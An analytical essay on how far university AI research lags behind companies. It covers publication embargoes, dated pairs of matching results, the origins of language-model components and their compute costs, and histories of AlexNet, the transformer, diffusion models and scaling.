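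OpenAI spent some of that time improving the product, so GPT-4 was not quite finished in August. But it could probably already get the exam scores that drew so much attention, because OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its later training on people's ratings.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design, hardware, training compute, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Other groups could match its scores with their own methods, but there is no date from which outsiders could repeat the experiment. A university group that matched those scores in March 2024 would have been 12 months behind the release and about 19 months behind the end of training. Outsiders can usually measure only the lag from release, because companies seldom reveal when they finished training.

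### How companies time their publications

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before release, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserves publication. One researcher there could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad.

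When a company embargoes a result, the lag measured from publication dates is too short. Suppose a company gets a result in January and publishes it in July, and a university group publishes the same result in October. The lag appears to be three months but is nine. If the university group publishes in May, it appears to be two months ahead when it was four months behind. If the company never publishes, the university group gets the credit however late it is.

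When a company announces a result without explaining its method, other groups must rediscover how it works, and the time they need counts towards their lag. A long lag may therefore reflect the company's secrecy more than the other groups' speed. Such announcements have become more common as the leading companies have disclosed less about their largest models.

Companies also sometimes announce a model months before releasing it. In Epoch AI's table of model dates, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a lag measured from the announcement is almost four months longer than one measured from the release. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and it lists the AI co-mathematician, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2026, as unreleased. A comparison with the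 best model on the market therefore understates how far ahead the companies' own researchers are.

Company failures are even harder to see than unreleased models. Fortune (2026) interviewed three current employees and one former employee of Google DeepMind and reported that the company's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. Readers can't learn about such delays from a release date alone. Universities also leave many failed projects unpublished, but some of the open projects described below publish their experiments as they run them, so their failed attempts are public. If a company abandons four attempts and announces only the fifth, it seems to have needed only the time the fifth took.

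### Dated pairs

To measure a lag, we choose a score or finding and compare the dates on which each side first reached it. The table lists five pairs in which a university or non-profit group matched a company, with the lag counted from the company's announcement or release.

| Company result | Later result | Lag | What the later group matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | Stanford's s1, January 2025 | 4.6 months | Scores on two mathematics tests |
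| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Berkeley's TinyZero, January 2025 | 4 days | The training method, on one kind of puzzle |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, March 2025 | 8 months | General quality on common tests |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, April 2025 | Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, December 2025 | 8 months | About half of 16 tests |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Marin's Snowball, October 2026 | 15 months | General quality, by Marin's own tests |

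"Matched" means something different in each row, and so does the amount of help that the later group had from companies.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI's o1-preview wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI showed that letting it reason for longer improved its results, but did not publish the method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest way to get the same effect.

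Muennighoff and colleagues began with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and collected about 59,000 difficult questions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated reasoning for each one. They chose 1,000 of these examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained the Qwen model on them for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they could replace its stop signal with the word "Wait", which made it continue and sometimes correct a mistake.

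The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a school mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA). A Berkeley group released Sky-T1, a model trained on 17,000 examples of reasoning from another Alibaba model, a few weeks before s1.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
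| OpenAI o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Stanford's s1 beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests but was far behind it on science, and it did not match the full o1 on any of the three tests. The AIME has only 30 problems, so s1's lead over o1-preview there is about four problems. s1 solved 15 of them without the word "Wait" and 17 with it.

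Muennighoff and colleagues' training run took about seven GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour, but Alibaba had already paid for nearly all the compute in the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If Alibaba used as much text for the 32-billion-parameter version, it needed about 3.7 × 10²⁴. That would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed, or roughly $5 million. Muennighoff and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade answers and sort questions by topic.

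The 4.6-month lag therefore measures how soon a university team could match one company's mathematics scores using models from three others. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking only in December 2024, so the team could hardly have used this recipe much earlier.

The s1 team also presented a graph of scores rising with the length of the reasoning, as OpenAI had done for o1. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that such a rise is easy to produce, because cutting a model's reasoning short lowers its score, and that it appears with or without training on another model's reasoning. A harder test is whether extra reasoning lifts a model above its normal score. On the AIME, it raised s1's score by those two problems.

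DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published the model's weights and described how it was trained. It had also trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers without giving the model any examples of reasoning to copy.

Four days later, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, reproduced this finding at Berkeley on a small scale. They trained a small version of Qwen2.5 using two GPUs and existing open training software, rewarding it for solving number puzzles from the game show Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The training cost less than $30. TinyZero learned only one kind of puzzle, so it was not a copy of R1, as The Independent's headline *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* implied.

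TinyZero came out more than four months after o1-preview but less than a week after R1, which suggests that most of the delay came from waiting for someone to publish a working method. It does not show that a university could have matched R1 itself in a week, since that would have needed much more compute.

### Fully documented language models

Several groups outside industry train language models from scratch and publish the weights, training data and code. The best-resourced is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's OLMo 2 models as competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models.

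*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the next generation's main reasoning model took 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on 1,024 H100s reserved for the project. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost $2.75 million. The figure includes crashes and restarts but leaves out most of the research that produced the recipe. A typical academic with four H100s would need 39 years to get the same number of GPU-hours.

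The table below compares the improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, with other fully documented models and with Alibaba's Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| | Parameters | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32 billion | 78.1 | 83.3 | 57.5 | 86.4 |
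| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 70.3 | 78.4 | 64.0 | 88.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 0.9 | 10.6 | 36.4 | 77.1 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 0.1 | 9.7 | 27.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 70.9 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 88.8 |

Olmo 3.1 Think beat Qwen 3 on seven of the 16 tests that Ettinger and colleagues report, although Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as many tokens. By this measure, Ai2 used its compute more efficiently than Alibaba. But Ai2 worked later, with more published research to draw on, and some of its training data came from other AI models. The last five-sixths of Alibaba's tokens may also have added only a few points to Qwen 3's scores.

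We can roughly compare these scores with the earlier ones for o1, because Ettinger and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues report similar scores for the same 32-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. It scored 70.3 and 72.6, respectively, on AIME 2024, and 61.8 and 62.1 on GPQA. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6 on AIME 2024, above o1's 74.4, but on GPQA it was still 16 points below o1-preview, which was 15 months old by then. Ai2 had caught up with o1 in competition mathematics but not in science. One likely reason is that a model can learn mathematical reasoning from a fairly small set of examples, while scientific knowledge depends more on the size of the model and the amount of text it has seen.

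The lag behind GPT-4 also depends on the test. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think, released 33 months after GPT-4 and 40 months after GPT-4 finished training, scored 86.4% on MMLU, the same score OpenAI reported for GPT-4. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems, while Olmo 3.1 Think solved 91.5% on a stricter version. Averaging the two tests would hide this difference.

Apertus is more clearly an academic project. *Apertus* (2025) reports that two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which granted them time on its Alps machine. In September 2025 it scored 70.2% on MMLU, about the same as the 70.0% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-3.5 two and a half years earlier. The gap partly reflects different aims. Its developers wanted a model that covers many languages and complies with the law on training data. They did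 not train it to write out long reasoning, which largely explains its AIME score. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reported in 2026 that the developers had continued the training with two trillion more tokens.

Marin began at Stanford and is now part of Open Athena, a non-profit. In 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Google's chips, and one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The model's design came largely from companies, since it follows the layout of Meta's Llama and matches Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, according to Marin's description.

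Its 2026 model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters but uses only about two billion of them for each token. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) reports that Snowball beats the 32-billion-parameter model on the tests chosen for that model's launch, with a tenth of the training compute. Feuer puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. More GPUs alone would not have closed the gap, because much of the difficulty came after the main training run, in the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. High-quality public data for this stage hardly exists, and Feuer says that other new labs buy private data and hire large engineering teams.

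Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Its main training run ended on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). At six operations per active parameter per token, the run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek had used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for its V3 model almost two years earlier, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro in April 2026. Marin is therefore about two years behind DeepSeek in the size of its largest training run. It got that close only because a foundation set up by the head of Nvidia and his wife donated the compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin had also grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

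The Marin team posted its plans and a forecast of the model's test performance during the run, and anyone could watch the results live. The date the model worked was therefore public, and a failure would have been too.

All these figures describe a group's lag on the day it released a model. If a group releases a large model once a year and is eight months behind on release day, it will be about 20 months behind just before the next release. Ai2's work since Olmo 3 has included a smaller experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model announced in March 2026, whose new design needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 (Ai2, 2026). *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software, released that October, for the next generation. Measured only by its largest models, Ai2's lag grew while it was doing useful research on efficiency.

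### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The lags people quote most often are between open-weight models and closed ones, which users can reach only through a company's service. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have a strictly higher estimated score. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months.

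The gaps are longer on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test in September 2026, and six to seven months on cybersecurity in October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

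*How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with private questions and four to six months on nine with public ones, probably because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is therefore probably too low, and counting unreleased closed models would widen the gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers who only publish weights don't receive.

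Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the gap peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, then narrowed to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025. The choice of test also affects the estimated lag for a single model. The first source pairs DeepSeek's V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a lag of 9.8 months, while SemiAnalysis treats V3 as having matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released only seven months earlier.

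Companies build the best open-weight models, so none of these figures measures an academic lag. The leaders in Epoch AI's table are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, all Chinese companies. Universities have a small part in the list. For example, Tsinghua University shares the credit for two of Z.ai's models. A gap of four months therefore mainly shows how quickly some well-funded companies catch up with others. DeepSeek used about nine times as much compute for V4 Pro as Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3.

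Academic labs probably lag much further behind closed models than behind open-weight ones. Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size, and the best open-weight models, which are much larger, were several months behind the closed ones. The two gaps come from different tests, so they can't simply be added, but the total lag is likely well over a year for general-purpose language models.

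### What a fair measurement would need

A fair comparison would date academic and company models by the same event, preferably the end of training, because companies choose when to announce. Companies could supply this date without revealing their methods. OpenAI recorded predictions of GPT-4's programming score before training finished, and a company could deposit a similar record with an outside body, to be opened when the model is released. The tests would need private questions, fixed in advance. It would also help to report each group's budget and to separate groups that train their own models, such as Apertus, from groups that adapt a company's model, as s1 did, because an average of the two would not represent either.

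Any measure of the lag must include results that nobody has matched yet. Suppose companies announce ten results, and universities match six of them after 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 months but have not matched the other four after two years. The average lag for the six is six months, but this leaves out the four with the longest lags. The median of all ten is 8.5 months, halfway between the fifth and sixth lags. Some of the four may be unmatched because no university tried, and we would need a survey of what groups attempted to tell that apart from failure. A contest with shared problems and deadlines, like CASP for protein structures, avoids several of these difficulties.

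Every pair in the table of lags begins with a company's result, so universities could only come second. A complete list would also include results that universities reached first and how long companies took to match them.

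## Where the components of today's systems came from

We can find results that universities reached first by tracing who introduced each component of a current language model. Companies no longer publish the designs of the best closed models, but a few open-weight models with full technical reports perform nearly as well. DeepSeek's V4 is a good example because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites the origin of most of the model's techniques. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. Moonshot's newer open-weight model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), uses the same basic kinds of components and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own tests.

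### Nine components

The table lists nine components of V4 and similar models, from oldest to newest, with the first paper to present each one in roughly the form that language models use now. Attention, for example, comes from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014).

| Component | What it does | First paper | Date | Where the authors worked |
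|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weighs the other words in a text by how relevant each one is | Bahdanau and colleagues | September 2014 | Jacobs University Bremen, Université de Montréal |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, so that the signal survives many layers | He and colleagues | December 2015 | Microsoft |
| Mixture of experts | Divides a layer into many small networks and uses only a few for each token | Shazeer and colleagues | January 2017 | Google, Jagiellonian University |
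| Transformer | Relies on attention to relate words to one another, so that it can process a whole text at once | Vaswani and colleagues | June 2017 | Google, University of Toronto |
| Preference training | Trains a model on people's choices between its outputs | Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | OpenAI, Google |
| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | Rescales the numbers passing between layers to a steady size | Zhang and Sennrich | October 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich |
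| Fast attention code (FlashAttention) | Calculates attention with fewer slow transfers to and from a chip's main memory | Dao and colleagues | May 2022 | Stanford, University at Buffalo |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning (GRPO) | Generates several answers to a question and reinforces those that beat the group's average | Shao and colleagues | February 2024 | DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Peking University |
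| Optimiser (Muon) | Decides how to shift the parameters after each training step | Jordan and colleagues | December 2024 | MIT, a start-up, an independent lead author |

Universities alone produced three of the nine (attention, RMSNorm and FlashAttention), companies alone produced two, and the other four had authors from both. Under Epoch AI's 30% rule, three of those four would count as industry. Only one of the transformer's eight authors and one of the seven on mixture of experts gave a university address, and about a quarter of the GRPO authors were university students interning at DeepSeek. The count would then be three for universities and five for companies. Muon is hard to place under either rule because its lead author had no institution.

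Even papers credited only to companies can be hard to classify as industry work. The residual-connections paper had four authors, two of whom were doctoral students at Chinese universities who did the work as interns at Microsoft. OpenAI was still a non-profit when it helped introduce preference training, although most counts include it as a company throughout.

DeepSeek changed several of these components for V4. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 61 layers. If each layer passed on only its own result and weakened the signal by 10%, about 0.2% of the signal would reach the end (0.9⁶¹). An ordinary residual connection avoids this by adding each layer's input to its output. V4 instead carries four parallel copies of the signal and mixes them between layers. The weights in each row and column of the mixing matrix add up to one, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal. DeepSeek also dropped the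 separate reward model that preference training usually needs and had V4 grade answers against written criteria, with a small amount of human annotation. It wrote its own attention code because a method from a later version of FlashAttention can make a result depend slightly on which other requests the chip is handling.

### Earlier versions of the same ideas

The balance between sectors depends on how far back we look, and three components look more academic than they do in the table when we trace their origins. Mixture of experts dates from 1991, when researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto trained small networks to specialise in different parts of a problem. Residual connections simplified the "highway networks" that the Swiss institute IDSIA had published seven months earlier. GRPO belongs to a family of methods that Ronald Williams of Northeastern University set out in 1992.

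RMSNorm is a simpler version of LayerNorm, which two University of Toronto researchers published in 2016 with Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked for both Toronto and Google. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) credited LayerNorm to Google. They took innovations from a survey of language models and counted how often the ten largest documented models had adopted each company's innovations. Google's were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's were adopted about a third as often. The study is useful for comparing companies with each other, but it does not compare them with universities, and a paper with Toronto authors can count toward Google's total.

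### A longer list

Nine components are too few to show a trend. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or of the earlier models behind them, and labels each technique as academic or industry. Barnett, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether limits on computing power would slow research into such techniques.

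| Date of technique | Academic | Industry | Academic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 2020–2021 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| 2022–2024 | 3 | 18 | 14% |
| All | 7 | 29 | 19% |

Universities' share fell as language models became commercially valuable, as the theory of research organisations predicts. But the numbers are small, and the labels are rough because Barnett has no category for joint work. LLM.int8(), a method for storing a model's numbers in less memory, counts as industry although its first author was at the University of Washington. So does ZeRO-Offload, which moves some training work from GPUs to ordinary processors, although its first author was at the University of California, Merced. Conversely, a 2024 project on training data counts as academic although many of its authors worked at companies.

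Developers also tend to cite their own work. Barnett notes that DeepSeek developed five of the 17 techniques catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and Meta developed four of those in Llama 3. Without these nine, the academic share rises from 19% to 26%.

Over the same period, universities wrote more of the papers on large language models, while companies supplied more of the techniques in leading models. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked institutions by the number of these papers they published from 2019 to 2024. Companies, especially Google, led at first, but by 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

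We can roughly estimate efficiency from Barnett's list, which has 18 industry techniques and three academic ones for 2022 to 2024. Dividing by Hao and colleagues' counts of foundation-model papers for those years gives about 12.6 adopted techniques per 1,000 industry papers and 0.6 per 1,000 academic papers. If we divide instead by each sector's share of supercomputer capacity (80% and 15%), the two are almost level, at 0.23 techniques per percentage point for industry and 0.20 for academia. On that measure, one more academic technique would put universities ahead. The per-paper figures are also unreliable, because Hao and colleagues covered only certain conferences and companies often publish techniques elsewhere.

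### Strengths and weaknesses of a parts list

A list of the components in today's systems reflects what engineers chose when they had a great deal of money at stake and a reason to use whatever worked best. A list of famous breakthroughs depends more on which products and press coverage people remember. The components list includes techniques that few people outside the field have heard of, such as RMSNorm, and it credits a university for a small improvement that a company later built into a famous product.

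However, companies choose which components to use. An idea enters the list only if it helps with the kind of model they want to build, so university advances in explaining how models work, or in improving very small models, will usually be absent. Researchers may also have published good ideas that nobody has tried on a large scale, and these would be missing from the list just as bad ideas are.

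A technical report written in 2026 doesn't need to cite the origins of neural networks or of the standard method for training them, although much of that work came from universities. A list of recent citations therefore understates academia's contribution to the whole system, but it is still a fair guide to where the latest improvements came from.

The list also goes out of date quickly. Rotary position embedding, a method for encoding word order, came from a Chinese company in 2021 and appears in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V4 uses it only in part. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3 uses no position method, which Raschka had not seen before in a model this close to the frontier.

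### How much compute the ideas needed

Barnett estimated the compute used to develop each technique by adding up the operations for every model in its original paper's experiments. Nine of the 36 techniques needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their developers could test them with a few training steps instead of a full run. About half of the 36 took no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s.

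The table converts some of Barnett's estimates into time on four A100s, roughly what a typical academic can use, assuming the GPUs run at 40% of their top speed.

| Technique | Barnett's label | Operations | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting rare words into fragments (2015) | Academic | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5 hours |
| AdamW, an optimiser (2017) | Academic | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Industry | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 22 hours |
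| RMSNorm (2019) | Academic | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Academic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 14 days |
| Balancing model size and data, "Chinchilla" (2022) | Industry | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 years |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts (2024) | Industry | 1.2 × 10²³ | 8 years |
| Ending training on high-quality data (2024) | Academic | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8 years |
| Predicting several tokens at once (2024) | Industry | 3.9 × 10²³ | 24 years |

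Six of the seven academic techniques needed fewer than 10²¹ operations, compared with 12 of the 29 industry ones. A typical university group could therefore have run the published experiments for most of the academic techniques and many of the industry ones, including the transformer.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and early trials, which may have used far more compute than the published ones. They also leave out later tests of whether a technique still helps in a very large model. On the other hand, the researchers might have managed with less compute if necessary.

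Some techniques for spreading a model over many chips need almost no computation, but researchers can't test them without the chips. Barnett estimates that one such method, from Nvidia and others in 2021, used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. A 2023 academic paper on processing very long texts used the equivalent of about 400, so university researchers can sometimes get access to large machines.

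Techniques that take little compute to develop may also be running out, or at least making up a smaller share of those that companies adopt. Excluding techniques that needed negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which would take four A100s about 63 years. Barnett studied only the main stage of training. The later stage, which includes preference training and reinforcement learning, has generally needed less compute, so universities may still be able to contribute there.

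### AlexNet

In 2012 the leading test of image recognition was the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet, a deep network that missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

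The basic design came from AT&T's Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of the same general type to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. The technology later read bank cheques. AT&T had the idea and the scientists more than twenty years before Toronto's result, but it did not extend the method to ordinary photographs. It would have struggled to do so in the 1990s, when computers were much slower and ImageNet did not exist.

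By 2012 Google had far more hardware than the Toronto group, but it had chosen a different method. That June, researchers from Google and Stanford described a network that had learned to detect cats in frames from YouTube videos after three days of training on 16,000 processor cores. They were trying to learn from unlabelled pictures, while the Toronto group used labelled ones and cheaper, better-suited chips.

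AlexNet does not fit the theory of research organisations well. The contest had an agreed score, which should have favoured companies, but a professor and two students won it by a wide margin. The hardware was cheap enough for a university, and few companies yet thought the method was worth a large investment. Google soon hired the three researchers, and in 2014 a Google team won the contest with an error rate of 6.7%. By this measure, industry was about two years behind academia.

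Databases can credit a result to the wrong sector when an author changes jobs before the paper is reprinted. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex, the catalogue they used, listed a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper as OpenAI's because Sutskever had moved there by then. The original paper had no company affiliation. The reprint had more than 18,000 citations, enough to distort OpenAI's total, so they removed it by hand.

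### Attention and the transformer

Neural translation systems in 2014 read a sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers. A second network then produced the translation from that list. Translation quality fell sharply for long sentences because the list had to hold all the information in the sentence.

Bahdanau and colleagues removed this bottleneck by letting the second network look back at the original sentence. Before writing each word, the network gives every word in the original a relevance score e, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

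weight of word j = exp(eⱼ) ÷ (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then averages what it has stored about the three words, using these weights. It learns during training to give good scores, without being told which English word matches which French one.

They tested the idea on English-to-French translation using BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation matches a human one. After about five days of training, their model scored 26.8, compared with 17.8 for the same type of model without attention. Longer training raised its score to 28.5, still below the 33.3 of a conventional translation system that used extra French text. On sentences containing only words the model knew, it scored 36.2 and the conventional system scored 35.6. Attention was a large improvement on other neural methods, but not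 yet a clear frontier result.

Google researchers published a neural translation system in the same month. It also came close to the conventional system's performance and ran on much more hardware, but it did not use attention. Google's researchers were already using attention by the end of 2014, and in September 2016 Google Translate began to switch to a neural system built around it.

In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, which relied on attention to relate words to one another instead of reading them one by one. This let chips process all the words of a training text at once, which made it much easier to train on large amounts of text. Seven of the eight authors were at Google or had recently left, and the eighth, Aidan Gomez, was a University of Toronto student who did the work at Google. They trained their models on one machine with eight GPUs.

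Many university groups had access to a machine like that and had known about attention for almost three years. Researchers at Edinburgh came close to the transformer in 2016 with a model that applied attention within a single text but still read it word by word. Universities therefore missed the transformer for reasons other than money, though Google may have spent far more on trials than the published experiments show. Google also had a clearer motive, because translation was already one of its products and it could profit immediately from a model that trained faster. The theory predicts that companies will lead in such a case.

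### Diffusion image models

Diffusion models produce pictures by removing noise. During training, the developer mixes random noise into a photograph and the network learns to estimate the noise that was added. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, and the mixture is 0.5 times the brightness plus 0.87 times a random number, here −0.3. The result is about 0.14. If the network correctly estimates the random number from the whole noisy picture, arithmetic recovers 0.8. To make a new picture, the developer starts from pure noise and has the network remove a little at a time.

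Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley introduced diffusion models in March 2015. The method attracted little interest at first because its images were poor and a 2014 method from Montréal produced sharper ones. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford developed a closely related approach. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley showed that a simplified diffusion model could match the best methods on some tests.

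Sohl-Dickstein joined Google soon after the 2015 paper, so the company employed the lead inventor of diffusion for about five years before the method became important. Google had the chips and expertise to develop it in that time, as did every other large AI company. University groups with modest budgets also had enough of both, since the first experiments were small.

In May 2021, 11 months after the Berkeley paper, OpenAI researchers published larger diffusion models that beat the established method on ImageNet pictures. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen, which turn written descriptions into pictures, followed in April and May 2022.

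In December 2021 researchers at LMU Munich and Heidelberg, with a co-author from the company Runway, also published a method that reduces the computation such models need by compressing the picture first and doing the diffusion on the compressed version. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours contains 786,432 numbers, and the version that became famous as Stable Diffusion compresses them to 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Training Stable Diffusion still took about 150,000 hours of A100 time, or more than four years on four chips. The start-up Stability AI supplied the computing power, and the model came out in August 2022 with weights that anyone could download, whereas Google had not released Imagen to the public.

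Universities were first to develop the idea, the version that made it competitive and the compression that reduced the compute it required, but they needed a company's hardware for the final product. This is what the theory predicts when a problem has no foreseeable product and early experiments take little compute.

### Scaling language models

In mid-2018, universities and companies were at a similar level in language-model research. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June of that year, combined the transformer with training on general text before any specific task. Training took about a month on eight GPUs, which a well-equipped university group could have afforded. Earlier that year, researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington had published ELMo, which also learned from general text first but did not use a transformer.

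The gap opened when OpenAI made the same kind of model much larger. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take four A100s about 20 years, so a typical academic group could not train a model of that size.

OpenAI had evidence that the extra size would help. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a Johns Hopkins physics professor working with OpenAI, and colleagues at the company published measurements of how a language model's error falls as the model grows. They found that the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%, and a thousand times as much cuts it by 29%. These gains look small, but they were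 predictable, and they led to new abilities that nobody had trained for directly.

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported the same general pattern in December 2017, for translation, language, images and speech. Baidu had a large research lab and the money to train bigger models, but it did not use the finding to build a much larger language model before OpenAI did.

Google invented the transformer, designed its own AI chips and, according to Cottier and colleagues, led the field in training compute for much of the 2010s. OpenAI began only in 2015 and had help from Microsoft from 2019. Yet by 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times as many as that of PaLM 2, Google's largest announced model. Meta had never used more than a sixth of the compute of the largest run.

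How long Google lagged behind OpenAI depends on the date we use. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind, which Google owned, published a larger model called Gopher in December 2021, 19 months later. But DeepMind had trained Gopher in November and December 2020, so its researchers had a comparable model after seven months and waited a year to announce it. Google waited longer to release a chatbot. It demonstrated one called LaMDA in 2021 but did not open a chatbot to the general public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

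OpenAI probably moved ahead of Google because of differences in judgement and incentives, since Google didn't lack money, chips, staff or knowledge. OpenAI's leaders were more confident that simply making models larger would improve them, and were willing to put most of a small organisation's resources into doing so. Google had many other uses for its chips, and a chatbot that often invented facts could have damaged its search business. Judgement and incentives may also explain why drug companies left it to DeepMind to build AlphaFold, though they had strong reasons to want accurate protein structures and the money to pursue them.

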